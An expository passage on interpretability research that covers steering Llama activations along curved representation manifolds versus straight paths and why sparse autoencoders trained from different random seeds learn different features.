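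Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the curves affect the output of Llama-3.1-8B. For temperature, age, year, colour and weekday, they divided the scale into five to ten bins and averaged the layer-19 activations in each. They moved in small steps from one average to the next, within the principal components that contained 90% of the variance. At each step they added the corresponding shift to the activation of a single base prompt and recorded the probabilities of a few words. The temperature prompt continued with "which is", and the words ranged from "freezing" and "chilly" to "hot" and "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path.

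This is evidence that position on the curve causally affects the output. It doesn't show that groups of SAE features steer well, because the path came from principal components, not an SAE. As Bhalla and colleagues describe the method, they measured each shift from the average of all the activations and added it to a prompt near the middle of the scale. The middle of a nearly straight scale is close to that average. Weekdays lie on a ring, where every day is a full radius from the average, so the steps in the weekday sweep trace a copy of the ring centred on the base day instead of the original ring.

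*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along a curved path with steering along a straight one. Goodfire's post *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (May 2026) presents the paper's weekday results. The researchers asked Llama questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages and moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or straight across.

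For comparison, they fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the model gives the possible answers when nobody steers it. The table shows how far the steered outputs strayed from this second curve over the whole path:

| Concept | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

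On average, the straight path strayed about 2.8 times as far as the curved one. Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues call this jumping teleportation, and it fits the chord calculation. Goodfire adds that the straight path made the model predict words that aren't days.

Part of the curve's advantage comes from the test's design. The steering path passes through each day's average activation, and the comparison curve passes close to each day's average output, so the two should agree at those points. The weekday result also doesn't show that Llama represents the time between days. Gupta and colleagues found seven separate states in this model, and its response to steering was smoother at layer 28 than at earlier layers.

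Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also searched for activations that would move the output along its curve, without requiring the activations to follow their own curve. The paths they found resembled the activation curve more than straight lines did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for these paths and 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, it was 0.47 and 0.24. This is better evidence that the two shapes are linked, since the search didn't assume the activation curve, although the match for ages is loose.

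They also tested a truly continuous variable, the position of a car in a small network trained to predict video frames. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up a hill, while steering along the straight path produced frames where the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous. These frames are more informative than the distance correlation of 0.99 they report for the same network. Some agreement in that correlation was guaranteed, because they computed the "output" probabilities from the distances between the activation and the average activation at each position.

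None of these experiments steered with an SAE feature. The straight path joined two averages, so steering along a single tile's direction might work better or worse. If curvature is the problem, steering with a tile should work fairly well between neighbouring values and badly between distant ones. Researchers could test this on the temperature features in Llama.

The closest example of steering with a learned group is an experiment on the image generator SDXL. Fel and colleagues laid a grid over a block's region and generated an image at each point. Moving across the grid in a pretzel block changed how the dough was twisted, braided or knotted. In a hat block, the brim angle, crown shape and orientation varied smoothly, and in a coffee block, the milk pattern and the spoon's position changed. The images show that a block can control variation within a concept, but not that it does so better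 than SAE features, because Fel and colleagues don't compare the two and there is no scale for checking whether a pretzel is halfway between two others.

### Different features from the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as reproduced if it got the same partner whether matched by encoder weights or by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

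Only 42% of the features passed, and only 30% did in SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that many tilings, or many sets of axes, can represent the same manifold equally well. The starting weights could then determine which one an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose had similarly suggested that different SAEs may find different linear approximations to a nonlinear representation.

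On a plain circle, though, this freedom would leave almost no trace in their count. Suppose two SAEs each tile the circle with eight equally spaced features, and one tiling is rotated relative to the other. Every tile is within 22.5 degrees of a tile in the other SAE, so its best match has a similarity of at least 0.92. Even with four features each, the worst possible gap is 45 degrees, which gives a similarity of 0.707 and just passes. (This assumes that the encoder weights line up as well as the decoder directions.)

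Tilings of different sizes don't explain the result either. If one SAE had 24 tiles for the circle and the other had 12, one-to-one matching would leave 12 of the 24 unmatched. Letting several features match the same counterpart would give those 12 a match, but when Paulo and Belrose allowed this, the share of reproduced features stayed essentially the same.

Two SAEs can differ more when a concept spans more dimensions. A compact code for a sphere in three dimensions has six features, one for each direction along each axis. If a second SAE learns a rotated set of axes, one of its features can be as much as 55 degrees from the nearest feature in the first, a cosine similarity of 0.58. So compact groups may be harder to reproduce than fine tilings of simple curves. Real curves are also less uniform than a circle, which may lead different SAEs to place their tiles in the same positions. That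 would explain why dictionaries of three sizes gave such similar tuning curves for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Some of the patterns that Paulo and Belrose found fit the geometric explanation. Fewer features recurred between training runs when TopK SAEs had a larger budget, and TopK SAEs were less consistent between runs than SAEs with an L1 penalty. In the circle calculation, all exact codes have the same loss for a TopK SAE with a large enough budget, while an L1 penalty gives some of them a lower loss than others.

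Other patterns fit the tiling explanation less well. Agreement between SAEs fell as dictionaries became wider, although finer tilings should be easier to match. It rose with longer training, which suggests some of the disagreement comes from SAEs that haven't finished learning. The features that activated least often were generally the least likely to recur, perhaps because they had received too little training.

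### Agreement on a single manifold

Bhalla and colleagues compared the SAEs they had trained on Llama with *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of vectors to another. They did this in three ways:

| What they compared | Agreement between SAEs |
|---|---|
| Decoder directions | weak |
| Activations on random text | slightly more consistent, but no clear alignment |
| Activations on inputs from one manifold | strong |

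They conclude that different SAEs preserve the same geometry even when their individual features differ. This is the most direct evidence for their explanation of instability, but they compared SAEs of different designs, while Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights. Two SAEs of the same design may disagree for other reasons.

The inputs may also explain some of the agreement. In templated prompts, little varies except the value of the concept, so any feature whose activation changes across the prompts probably follows that value. Random text varies in thousands of ways, so SAEs have far more opportunities to differ. Repeating the comparison on equally uniform prompts about something discrete, such as company names, would show how much of the agreement depends on the manifold.

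### Other explanations for the same weaknesses

Feature absorption can make a label unreliable even when no curve is involved, because the feature doesn't activate on some of the texts its label describes. Absorption seems less likely to explain why SAEs disagree. Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption gets worse with longer training, but agreement between their SAEs improved with longer training. They also found no absorption in the SAEs they trained, although they warn that the standard test may not suit the part of the model they studied.

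Correlated concepts are a stronger alternative explanation for differences between SAEs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, notes that if two concepts always occur together, no reconstruction loss can reliably separate them without further assumptions. One SAE might then learn a single feature for both, while another splits them arbitrarily between two features. This could happen even if each concept were a straight direction.

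Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to optimisation. The SAE loss has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change to the weights can improve, and different starting weights lead to different ones. This is compatible with the geometric explanation, since two equally good tilings of a manifold are both optima. But training could also reach different optima even if every concept were straight.

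In published comparisons, SAE features have steered worse than the difference between two average activations. Both are straight directions, so curvature can't fully explain why SAE features steer poorly. Another cause may be that some features respond to the right texts but have little effect on the output.

The benchmark of 48 synthetic shapes could show whether geometry or optimisation is the main reason SAEs learn different features. Researchers would train several SAEs on it that differ only in their starting weights, then count the features that recur across SAEs for each type of shape. An SAE has no freedom to rotate its features on a straight segment but a lot on a sphere. If geometry causes most of the differences, the SAEs should learn the same features for segments and different ones for spheres. If the features differ about as much for both, optimisation is the better explanation,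 because the shapes occur independently, which rules out correlated concepts as the cause.
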